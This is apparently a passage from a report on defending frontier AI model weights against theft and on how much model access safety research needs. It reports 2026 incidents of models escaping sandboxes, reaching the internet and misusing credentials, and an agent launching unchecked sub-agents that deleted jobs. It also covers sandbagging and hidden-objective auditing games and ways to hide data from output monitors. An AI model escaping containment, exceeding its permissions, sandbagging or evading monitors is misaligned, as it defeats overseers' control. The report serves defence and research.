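These two measures do little about a researcher who already has an approved sandbox. Two-person authorisation controls who gets in, and a list of permitted programs has to include whatever runs the researcher's code. Anthropic acknowledged this gap by placing "sophisticated" insiders outside the scope of the 2025 protections. It defines them as insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, which includes everyone who runs code beside the weights.

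*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentary, lists ten controls on the weights, including egress limits, two-party approval and a requirement that privileged cloud users log in again every hour. Anthropic withholds its caveats on six of the ten from the public version of its own report and doesn't identify which six. Sophisticated insiders and states that use previously unknown software flaws remain out of scope, and Anthropic says no frontier AI developer can currently stop them.

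However, Anthropic tightened some controls during a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

Anthropic has also looked at a stricter option, air-gapped systems, which have no outside network connection. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototype environments under extreme security practices and run its own workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It did not publish the measured reduction or build the physical security such a site would need, but it plans to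 move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon.

### Checking a model's text against a replay

A server that answers customers has to send out text, so its output cannot be restricted to almost nothing, as an isolated research machine's can. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives about ten pages, or 30 KB, a day. For 100 million users this adds up to 3 TB a day, which is more than the whole reference model, so no limit on total volume can distinguish theft of the weights from normal use.

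A thief who controls such a server could hide data in ordinary-looking answers and collect it through customer accounts. Brown and colleagues made rough estimates for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and a thief with 200,000 accounts. Stealing the uncompressed model through text would take about 16 years, and a version compressed 32-fold about six months. If the provider has a 0.1% chance per day of noticing, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes four days. Brown and colleagues warn that the estimate ignores how a busier thief would be easier to detect.

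Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a defence that uses the predictability of language models. The random numbers that decide which token a model draws come from a formula with a starting value called a seed. Someone who knows the prompt, the model and the seed can therefore work out which tokens the server should have produced. The check has three steps:

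1. A separate machine logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the model version.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of them at random and runs them again with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates if the answers differ more than they should.

The check takes less computing time than generating the answers again because the verification server can process a complete answer in one pass instead of token by token.

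Honest servers also produce small differences. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and this order can change with how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally likely to be drawn, a rounding difference can decide between them. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each observed token is under such honest variation and flag the unlikely ones. To avoid being flagged, a thief can hide data only in the variation that this check allows.

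For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, they found that this leaves room for less than 0.5% of the information the traffic could otherwise carry, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of cases. Stealing the weights would therefore take at least 200 times as long. In their example, a server sends out 1 TB a day and holds a 1 TB model, so the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. The same factor would turn the 40 hours for the compressed reference model into about 11 months.

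The bound holds only if the thief does not control the verification server or the logs, cannot predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to send signals, such as varying the time between answers. Rinberg and colleagues aim mainly to help a company move from level 3 to level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 4 stops most standard operations by leading state-level attackers, and level 5 plausibly stops the most capable states.

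A company that runs this check for years will see many harmless mismatches, and even a small false-alarm rate will produce many false alarms over that time. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. They developed a test that adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1% or less, however long it runs.

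The test works like a series of bets. It looks for mismatches at places where no near-tie explains them, and first measures how often honest answers contain one. Call the upper estimate of that rate *q*. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the test multiplies it by

$$E = 1 + \lambda\,(A - q)$$

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, *λ*, depends only on earlier answers. Suppose *q* is 5% and *λ* is 4. An answer with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the evidence by 4.8, and one without multiplies it by 0.8. For an honest server, the average factor is

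$$0.05 \times 4.8 + 0.95 \times 0.8 = 1$$

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A theorem from 1939, Ville's inequality, says that a fair bet of this kind has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning 1 into 200. The test raises an alarm at 200. This accounts for half of the 1%, and the other half covers the possibility that the estimate of *q* was too low. If a thief's changes cause suspicious mismatches in every second answer, the evidence passes 200 after about eight answers.

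Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four open models with simulated series of 250 answers. Honest servers never set off an alarm. The test caught every thief who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed and leaks slowly is harder to catch. On one model, the test caught every leak of 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed every leak of 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest answers vary more.

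At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the 144 GB copy of the reference model would take about 38 trillion tokens. A server producing a million tokens per second, all of them for the thief, would need more than a year. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers, so the test is a reasonable defence for weights but a poor one for small secrets. The guarantee also holds only while the prompts, model and server software resemble those the provider used to measure *q*, and a software update could require a new measurement.

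Neither method protects a sandbox where researchers can run any code they choose. A replay shows whether a server followed its program. If the program itself writes weights into its output, the replay will produce the same output and the leak will go undetected. Rinberg and colleagues exclude the similar case of a model whose intended behaviour reveals its own weights. Replay therefore suits services in which the provider wrote the program, such as text generation. It could also work for fixed requests for activations, although a vector of 10,000 numbers can hide more data than a token because it has many last digits that vary harmlessly.

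Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether answers to real users come from a specific set of weights. It also added digital signatures to all of its internal token traffic to detect changes in transit. The signatures have exposed one harmless and extremely rare error.

### Weights that only approved hardware can decrypt

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but the processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Normally, an administrator of the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by using processors that keep a program's memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before the provider releases the decryption key, the chip has to prove which software it is running, a step called attestation. It calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip.

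A provider could use confidential computing on its own premises to stop administrators from accessing the weights. It could also send encrypted weights to an evaluator's or a government's data centre without having to trust the people there. If the two sides agree on a program, the evaluator can run secret test questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's data.

Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes a version of this that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026 under the name Weight Custody Manifest. The model's builder signs a list of conditions, and a server called a key broker enforces them:

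1. The program that wants the weights asks the broker for a random challenge that is valid only once.
2. The processor, and if required the GPU, signs a statement containing the challenge and the fingerprint of the running program.
3. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, recent and not revoked.
4. If everything matches the conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this program can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

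OPAQUE ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration instead runs the broker and the program in one ordinary Python process, with invented hardware evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 of its tests pass, but they check only the protocol's logic, not a GPU's signature. A company that wants to rely on the standard has to repeat the hardware test on its own machines.

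Physical attacks are the most serious limitation. Researchers have attacked confidential-computing chips this way, and someone who extracts a chip's signing key can produce valid proofs for an unprotected machine, which the broker cannot distinguish from proofs for a protected one. This matters most when the weights are in a building that the provider doesn't control.

Attestation has a more basic weakness when researchers can run any code they write, because it proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. If the approved program is a researcher's script, the hardware will decrypt the weights for it and shield it from inspection, even if it copies them. The provider therefore has to approve a fixed outer program that runs the script in a restricted space and controls what leaves. That outer program is another sandbox with an output check, and it can have the same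 flaws.

### Isolation failures in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, sandboxes failed to contain code that AI models wrote and ran during tests or training. Sandboxes serve the same purpose when a researcher or an AI research agent runs code beside the weights.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside organisation ran the test environment and had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of it. Their instructions said they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

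Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new practices for partners add others. Before an evaluation, the partner should have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and preferably inside a second one. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured. A monitor should end the run as soon as the model leaves the permitted scope. When Anthropic searched the records of its own recent tests, it found no escapes from its sandboxes but several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere.

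An AI agent can also do damage entirely inside the boundary. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the new agents. Anthropic learned of the problem only because the jobs were gone, so an agent that had only read a file of weights might have gone unnoticed.

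In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw from a sandbox that was meant to be sealed. In August, it paused some of its training for two weeks and, as SecurityWeek reported, began to restructure its research systems. Code from models or other untrusted sources now had to run in stronger sandboxes, and the restructuring was meant to prevent a break-in at one job from opening a path to the internet or the internal network.

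On 20 September, another model in training reached the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that it got out through a loophole in DNS, which translates website names into network addresses. Administrators easily overlook DNS because nearly every program uses it. OpenAI's monitoring detected the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

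OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks later, describes the replacement as an offline environment with several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these layers before and after resuming training. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. Communication between tasks can also undermine egress limits, because the tasks can split a stolen file and use each other's allowances to send it out.

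In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI makes sandboxes the first stage of its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

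A fast stop is much more useful with an egress limit. Suppose a sandbox holds the reference model, and a breach goes unnoticed for 15 minutes before someone orders a stop. On an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, about 1.2 TB would leave before the sandbox stops, enough for eight copies of the 144 GB version. The last 35 seconds account for only 44 GB. A limit of 1 MB per second would reduce the total to less than 1 GB. Even if the shutdown failed for two and a half hours, as it did in September, the thief would have about 10 GB, or 7% of one compressed copy.

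## Expiry, budgets and revocation

Ending a permission, like shutting down a leak quickly, prevents further loss but does not recover what has already left. A permission can end on a set date (expiry) or when the provider withdraws it early (revocation).

| What the provider granted | How the provider can end it | What the holder may still have |
|---|---|---|
| A credential, such as an API key | refuse it from then on | everything she obtained with it |
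| A session or running job | stop the process and clear its memory | results already sent |
| An adapter on the server | unload or delete it | text and scores from the tuned model |
| A search index over training data | close the connection | counts and excerpts |
| Exported activations | no way | the vectors, for any later analysis |
| A downloaded adapter | only refuse to load it | the file |
| Facts, such as the width of the residual stream | no way | the knowledge |

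The last row differs slightly for an AI agent. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider can delete its conversation and notes, but not the messages the agent has already sent elsewhere.

Revocation also depends on someone noticing a problem. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had been able to use models outside their assigned work for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could also use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

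The contractors did not take any weights. If a similar key had given them access to the reference model's weights over a connection limited to 1 MB per second, they could have copied about 5 GB during the 90 minutes, and 1.2 TB during the two weeks before anyone knew. If the key had expired after four hours, they could have copied at most 14.4 GB with it. They could have used the same flaw to get another key, but each attempt would have given Anthropic another chance to notice.

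### A lease, step by step

A lease is a grant of access that expires unless someone renews it. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to replace permanent high-level access to its weights with temporary access carrying the fewest permissions necessary. The two-person approval system it introduced in May 2025 was part of those plans. Anthropic expected the system to restrain employees and to make a single hacked account less useful to a thief.

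Narrower grants can work the same way. Suppose a researcher wants to train an adapter that makes the reference model admit mistakes more readily, and expects the run to take three hours.

1. **Request.** She lists the model version, the data, the calls she needs (`forward_backward`, `optim_step` and `sample`), how much she wants to download, and a duration of four hours. She also states her purpose, which a reviewer can compare with the other terms. For example, a study of honesty does not need a call that exports weights.
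2. **Approval.** A second person accepts or changes the terms. For routine requests, a program can do this.
3. **Credential.** The provider issues a credential to the job instead of the researcher. It contains the job's identity, the permitted calls and the expiry time, with a digital signature that only the provider can produce. If someone changes the expiry time from 18:00 to 20:00, the signature no longer matches.
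4. **Use.** At every call, the server checks the signature, the time, the job and the remaining budget.
5. **Expiry.** At 18:00, the server refuses new calls and ends the session.
6. **Clean-up.** The provider deletes what the job produced or moves it to an archive.

Servers can check a signed credential without contacting its issuer, which is fast but makes the credential hard to revoke early. The provider can have every server consult a list of revoked credentials, or it can make credentials expire soon enough that waiting for expiry does little harm. If a credential lasts one hour and transfers are limited to 1 MB per second, its holder can transfer at most 3.6 GB before it expires.

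Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) gives this reason for making privileged cloud users log in again every hour. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, so a stolen credential should be useless on the thief's own computer. Tying the credential to one job would also stop a thief who is already inside the network from using it elsewhere.

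Together AI's *API Reference* describes a Tinker-compatible training server on which ending a session properly takes several commands. `kill_session` ends an active session, and `unload_model` frees the memory its adapter uses. The researcher's program can also send a regular `session_heartbeat` to keep the session alive, which would let a server close sessions whose heartbeats have stopped.

Saved checkpoints need a separate `delete_checkpoint` call. If the researcher has loaded her adapter on a second server to generate text, the provider must remove it there too. The training server works asynchronously, accepting a request immediately and returning the result later, so the provider must decide whether a request from 17:59 may still return a result at 18:05.

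A lease should specify which of these calls it covers. One call registers an additional server for generating text, and another sends the current weights to all registered servers. If the provider did not restrict these two calls, a user could register her own machine and might receive the weights of the model she was training, and ending her lease would not remove her copy.

### Adding up the leases

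A time limit does little to stop a thief who can request another lease. On the reference model, a four-hour lease at 1 MB per second lets out at most

$$14{,}400\ \text{s} \times 1\ \text{MB/s} = 14.4\ \text{GB}$$

or 0.7% of the weights. But 139 such leases cover all of them, and a thief with a compressed copy needs far fewer. The table assumes that each person gets one lease per working day.

| Version of the weights | Size | Leases needed | One person | Ten people |
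|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 TB | 139 | 28 weeks | 14 days |
| 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 35 | 7 weeks | 4 days |
| 1.15 bits per weight, shown to work on a small model | 144 GB | 10 | 2 weeks | 1 day |

Someone who approves requests one at a time would have no reason to refuse the tenth after approving the first nine. The provider needs a ledger, a shared record of how much data all leases on a model have released. If *B* is the model's total budget, *uᵢ* the data that finished lease *i* released, and *rⱼ* the amount reserved for open lease *j*, then the amount still available is

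$$B - \sum_i u_i - \sum_j r_j$$

Reserving data before a job starts prevents simultaneous requests from exceeding the data budget. Suppose 10 GB remain and two jobs each request 8 GB at once. If the server subtracts data only after it has left, both requests pass the check and both jobs start. The server therefore has to check the balance and reserve the data in one step, then return any unused amount to the budget when the lease ends.

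The provider would set *B* at 14.4 GB to release no more than a tenth of the smallest copy in the table. A single four-hour lease at 1 MB per second could use that up, so each lease also needs its own limit in bytes. At 144 MB per lease, the budget covers 100 leases, each with room for 7,200 residual-stream vectors.

An annual budget has the same weakness as one that resets every session, because a thief keeps what he took before the reset. If the model will be worth stealing for three years, the three annual budgets must add up to well below the size of a usable copy. Fine-tuned versions contain nearly the same weights as their base model, so they should share its budget. Otherwise, a thief could take more of those weights each time the provider released a new version.

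A budget for the whole model also limits what several accounts can take together, since it counts data sent to any account. But one careless user could exhaust everyone's allowance, so the provider needs per-user limits as well. It also has to count things other than bytes, such as logprobs, probes on a single prompt, submissions to a scoring server, and use of differential privacy budgets.

Lease records have to cover a longer period than the theft. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because it caught several attacks on customers only by looking across many requests. If a thief slowly copied the uncompressed weights using one lease per working day, a provider that kept lease records for only 30 days would never see more than about 15% of the theft. Byte totals reveal very little about anyone's research,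 so the provider can keep them for the model's whole life even if it deletes the prompts much sooner.

### What expiry costs researchers

Expiry conflicts with replication because another group checking a result needs the same version of the model, and often the same adapter, a year or more later. Without them, a finding can become impossible to test even when everyone agrees it should be tested. This can happen to findings about the GPT-4o models that OpenAI is retiring.

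The provider can avoid much of this conflict by ending access without deleting anything. It can move an adapter to an archive and require a new lease to load it. An attention-only adapter for the reference model is 312 MB, so a thousand of them need less than a sixth of the space of one base model. The provider also has to keep the base model and the software that runs it, and protect them for as long as they exist. If it considers further outside access too dangerous, it could have a trusted third party rerun the experiment and publish the scores.

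Short leases also make long training runs difficult. A ten-day run would need 60 four-hour leases, and a researcher who misses one renewal at night loses time even if she can resume from a checkpoint. Renewing every lease automatically solves this but amounts to permanent access. Separating the approval from the credential works better. A person approves ten days and a total budget once, and the server then issues a new credential every hour as long as the job is running the approved program and has budget left. If someone withdraws the approval, the job stops within an hour.

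Approvals slow down exploratory work most, because the researcher does not know hours ahead what she will want to try. If she tests 20 small variations a day and a colleague spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take five hours of the colleague's day. The provider could instead approve a type of experiment for a week, such as any prompts at one layer, up to 200 MB of data. The reviewer would have less to check, but the limits on data would still apply.

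AI safety researchers make a good case that making dangerous permissions rare helps even if some staff will always need direct access to the weights, because security staff can watch the remaining cases more closely. Suppose 1,000 researchers each start ten jobs a week beside the weights, and reviewers can thoroughly examine 50 of those 10,000 jobs, or 0.5%. If only 100 researchers still need direct access, and only for one job in twenty, there are 50 such jobs a week and the reviewers can examine them all. This assumes that reviewers can recognise a theft, which is difficult with long programs.

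### Employees who can request access

Leases are meant to restrain the people who can obtain them, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded those people from its security standard as "sophisticated" insiders. The exclusion was in a footnote, and the standard otherwise covered theft by employees. The footnote treated temporary access to systems that process the weights like permanent access, so moving an employee to leases did not bring her back within the standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders who were working for a state.

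Anthropic's reason was that the standard mainly addressed the danger of models helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That danger depends on many people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a widely shared trick for bypassing them was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is sensible when the threat is terrorists, but weaker when it is a rival company or government, which needs only one copy.

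People also disagreed about who counted as an insider. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that the term clearly meant Anthropic's own staff, not employees of the cloud companies that run its models. In a related discussion, one critic thought a broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Someone from Anthropic replied that he had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the footnote's wording was broader. A company that uses a lease system has to settle this, because it must list who may make a request.

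The footnote no longer appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version. The policy now recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, explicitly including the company's chief executive, gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation applies only once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. It is addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it on its own.

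GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, notes that the policy's February 2026 rewrite did not weaken any existing protections. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders continued in practice, since Anthropic's August risk report still put them out of scope. For the same future stage of AI, Anthropic does plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders.

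### AI agents as holders

An AI agent can hold a lease as an employee can, but it may make requests much faster than people can review them. If 100 agents each request a lease every ten minutes, they make 14,400 requests a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 60 reviewers. One reason Anthropic gave for its 2026 security effort was that its own use of agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access.

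Reviewers are also easy to mislead. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 describes how employees approve commands for its coding agent. Their review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant to the task, probably because they almost never encounter one. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking. Reviewers would probably give a well-written justification for a lease similarly little scrutiny.

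Anthropic used a second AI model to look for harmful actions in the agents' work. In an early test on 187 invented transcripts of subtle attacks, it caught 91%. In real use, it flagged about 10,000 actions a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. By August 2026 the number of transcripts read had risen to about 50 a week, according to ai.rud.is, but monitoring coverage still varied widely. One monitor covered 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal tool-using traffic.

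Approval of an agent's lease should depend mainly on the lease's terms, rather than the agent's stated purpose. A program can grant any request that stays within an agreed list of calls and the remaining budget, and send the rest to a person. An investigator can still compare the stated purpose with what the agent did afterwards.

An agent might also pass its credential to another agent. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways its user had not intended. The provider can avoid this by never giving the agent the credential. Instead, the agent sends its request to a separate program, which identifies the job, attaches the credential and forwards the request. Anthropic similarly asks outside partners who test its models' hacking skills to keep API keys outside the sandbox.

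Limits on individual agents do not stop them from combining their results, such as readings from the two sides of a weight matrix. The provider can limit this by counting each agent's use against the budget of the person or project that started it. If an agent starts others, they should share its remaining budget. For example, an agent with 144 MB left could give ten helpers 14.4 MB each. The helpers should not receive any permission the first agent lacks, and their leases should end no later than its own.

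Very short leases, like the 30-second grant in AgentCap, may suit agents better than people. A human researcher would find it exhausting to request permission for every step, but an agent can get a decision in a fraction of a second if a program handles the request.

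## Which research each kind of access supports

Narrow grants of access are worthwhile only if they allow useful research. In an early attempt to find out whether they do, Bucknall and Trager (2023) counted the kinds of access that published safety research had used, then asked researchers what access they needed.

### What papers used in 2023

Bucknall and Trager began with safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020. They added papers that cited these and filtered both groups for relevance, which left 66. For each, they recorded how the researchers had reached the model they studied:

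| Research area | Their own organisation's model | API | Open model | Several of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models more honest or helpful) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unusual inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Nearly every paper sampled text from a model, and almost three quarters of the alignment papers also fine-tuned one. Evaluation papers rarely needed more than text, though text from related models of several sizes was preferable. Interpretability papers made the most use of models' internals, reading and changing activations slightly more often than weights or gradients.

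The counts are a better measure of the access researchers usually use than of the access they need. Company researchers wrote 37 of the 66 papers and co-wrote another ten with university researchers, and someone who already has the weights has no reason to find out whether less access would be enough.

Of 12 researchers interviewed, seven, all academics, said that the access available to them decided which projects they took on. Eight complained about missing information. In one published case, a researcher had attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned that the model had probably never had such training. People who evaluated models mostly found prompting sufficient, though expensive. For interpretability, one interviewee said "you'd need everything", while another thought that some methods, such as tracing where a model uses a fact, could work without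 revealing the numbers inside the model.

Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API with logits, a choice of sampling methods, stable versions, fine-tuning, model families and more information about each model. They left out access for reading and changing model internals because they considered it too sensitive and the methods too immature.

Much of this is now out of date. One interviewee said that no interpretability technique was practical on the largest models, but interp-engine now reads activations from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two items on the recommended list are harder to get because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and most commercial providers no longer return logprobs. The finding that evaluators can manage with text is also weaker now, because it assumes that a model shows its abilities when asked.

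### Open weights, weak models

Publishing a model's weights does not ensure that anyone studies it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked up the score on the MMLU knowledge test of the largest open model in each of 184 interpretability papers. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although much better open models were available.

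NDIF's developers suggest that engineering is part of the reason researchers choose small models. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory, spread over several machines, before an experiment can start. The explanation is plausible, but they built NDIF to solve this problem, and the survey did not ask researchers why they chose a small model. Some researchers prefer small models because these are easier to understand.

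Because all of these weights were public, the survey does not directly measure how much research is prevented by secrecy, but it does show that permission was not the only obstacle. For a university group without a cluster, a probe score from a model that somebody else runs may be more useful than a 2 TB download.

### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. Because the organisers know what was planted, they can compare how much each kind of access helps the second team.

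Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model it had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide this objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the successes to access to the weights and the training data, and reports that the team with only an API failed. However, only one team was limited to an API, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data. Searching the training data might have been enough, and a data view could have allowed that without access to the weights.

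*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a game about a harder problem, sandbagging, in which models deliberately underperform in tests. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One of these, Cedar, had 70 billion parameters but imitated a model with 8 billion unless its prompt began with a secret string. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the list of available tools was indented with the usual four spaces instead of two. The red team also gave some models harmless oddities, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to provoke false accusations.

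The blue team had all the weights from the start. The rules restricted what it could do with them:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted methods | reading transcripts, prompting, deception probes | also training on up to 16 correct answers per test |
| Working time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Models judged correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

After phase one, the blue team suspected all three honest models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for release. In phase two, the team trained Cedar on a single correct answer and caught it when its scores jumped. Training also cleared an honest model that switched languages. But the team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking tasks, so it became less sure about Oak, which it had rightly suspected earlier. Later analysis suggested that such training would have exposed Oak.

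Training mattered most, and a managed job that accepts one example would have been enough. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models, while training on other tests did not work. Sandbagging was still hard to detect because training sometimes improved honest models too. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a planted password may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for their own reasons.

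The deception probes would have improved the blue team's guesses in phase one, but the team did not trust them because double negatives triggered them and it had no good way to check which detections were real. The team was also 95% confident that Yew, an honest model, was sandbagging, a mistake that had little to do with model access. The red team had padded this 8-billion-parameter model with layers that do nothing, so that it looked large and incompetent. A truthful note about Yew's origin would probably have prevented the mistake.

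### Text in unusual formats

Sheshadri and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale, with AI agents as auditors. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. In each attempt, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could chat with one version and use one extra tool. The agent made 16 attempts on each version with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right.

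| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

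The three best tools return only text, but they require control over the prompt format, which many chat products don't give. For instance, the auditor must be able to leave out the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. This control reveals hardly anything about the weights, but it carries a risk of misuse, because writing the start of a model's answer is also a known way to get around refusals.

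Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or changed activations. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Steering for honesty did the most harm, because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued these false leads.

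In other cases, activations helped the agent. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But with each of two of the text tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found the same ranking with models that kept a secret, such as the user's gender. Beginning the model's answer for it, or having it write the user's next message, revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Methods based on activations also helped consistently, but less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without computing anything that involves the secret.

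An earlier draft reported much better results for activations in the third setting, where the model knows a secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attributed these results to the training data, which contained almost nothing unrelated to the secret, so traces of it appeared everywhere. When they added ten times as many ordinary conversations, the methods became far less effective. Any experiment with planted behaviours may have this problem, which can make deeper access look more valuable than it would be on a commercial model.

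Access to text alone also has clear limits. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a 2026 study, models secretly served a particular person or organisation in a narrow set of situations. Five text-based techniques detected this loyalty 0% of the time, even when the auditors knew which situations to test. To detect it, the auditors needed to know whom the model served.

Access to activations can also have uneven effects within a single study. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested medical models with planted biases. Three methods that used activations all helped an auditing agent find a racial bias, but steering reduced its success at finding an age bias by 0.21. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), a language model wrote audit reports with or without evidence from another model's internals. Adding this evidence alone did not make the reports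 better grounded, and the auditor still wrote plausible reports when shuffling had made the evidence meaningless.

Most of these auditors were language models that handled noisy output badly, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of their tools. These results therefore aren't a good reason for a company to refuse access to activations. But an auditor given activations without time to learn what they mean may do worse than one with a flexible text interface.

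### How much one layer adds

Goyal and colleagues measured access in smaller steps. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and the number of the model's layers it could read.

The value of access depended on the task. One auditor estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Reading hidden layers reduced its average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but small auditors. This is expected because the difference in treatment depends only on the classifier's outputs.

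A second auditor had to notice when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. When it saw only the classifier's final decision, it did no better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, seeing the raw score behind the decision improved the auditor's performance by 0.08 on average, seeing the last hidden layer by 0.06, and seeing the first hidden layer by 0.05. The same concern applies to every operation under mediated access, because a researcher sees only what the provider's server returns. The classifiers in this test took only five numbers as input, so the gains may be different for a language model, but a few activations could still help a researcher check that the server is running the model she asked for.

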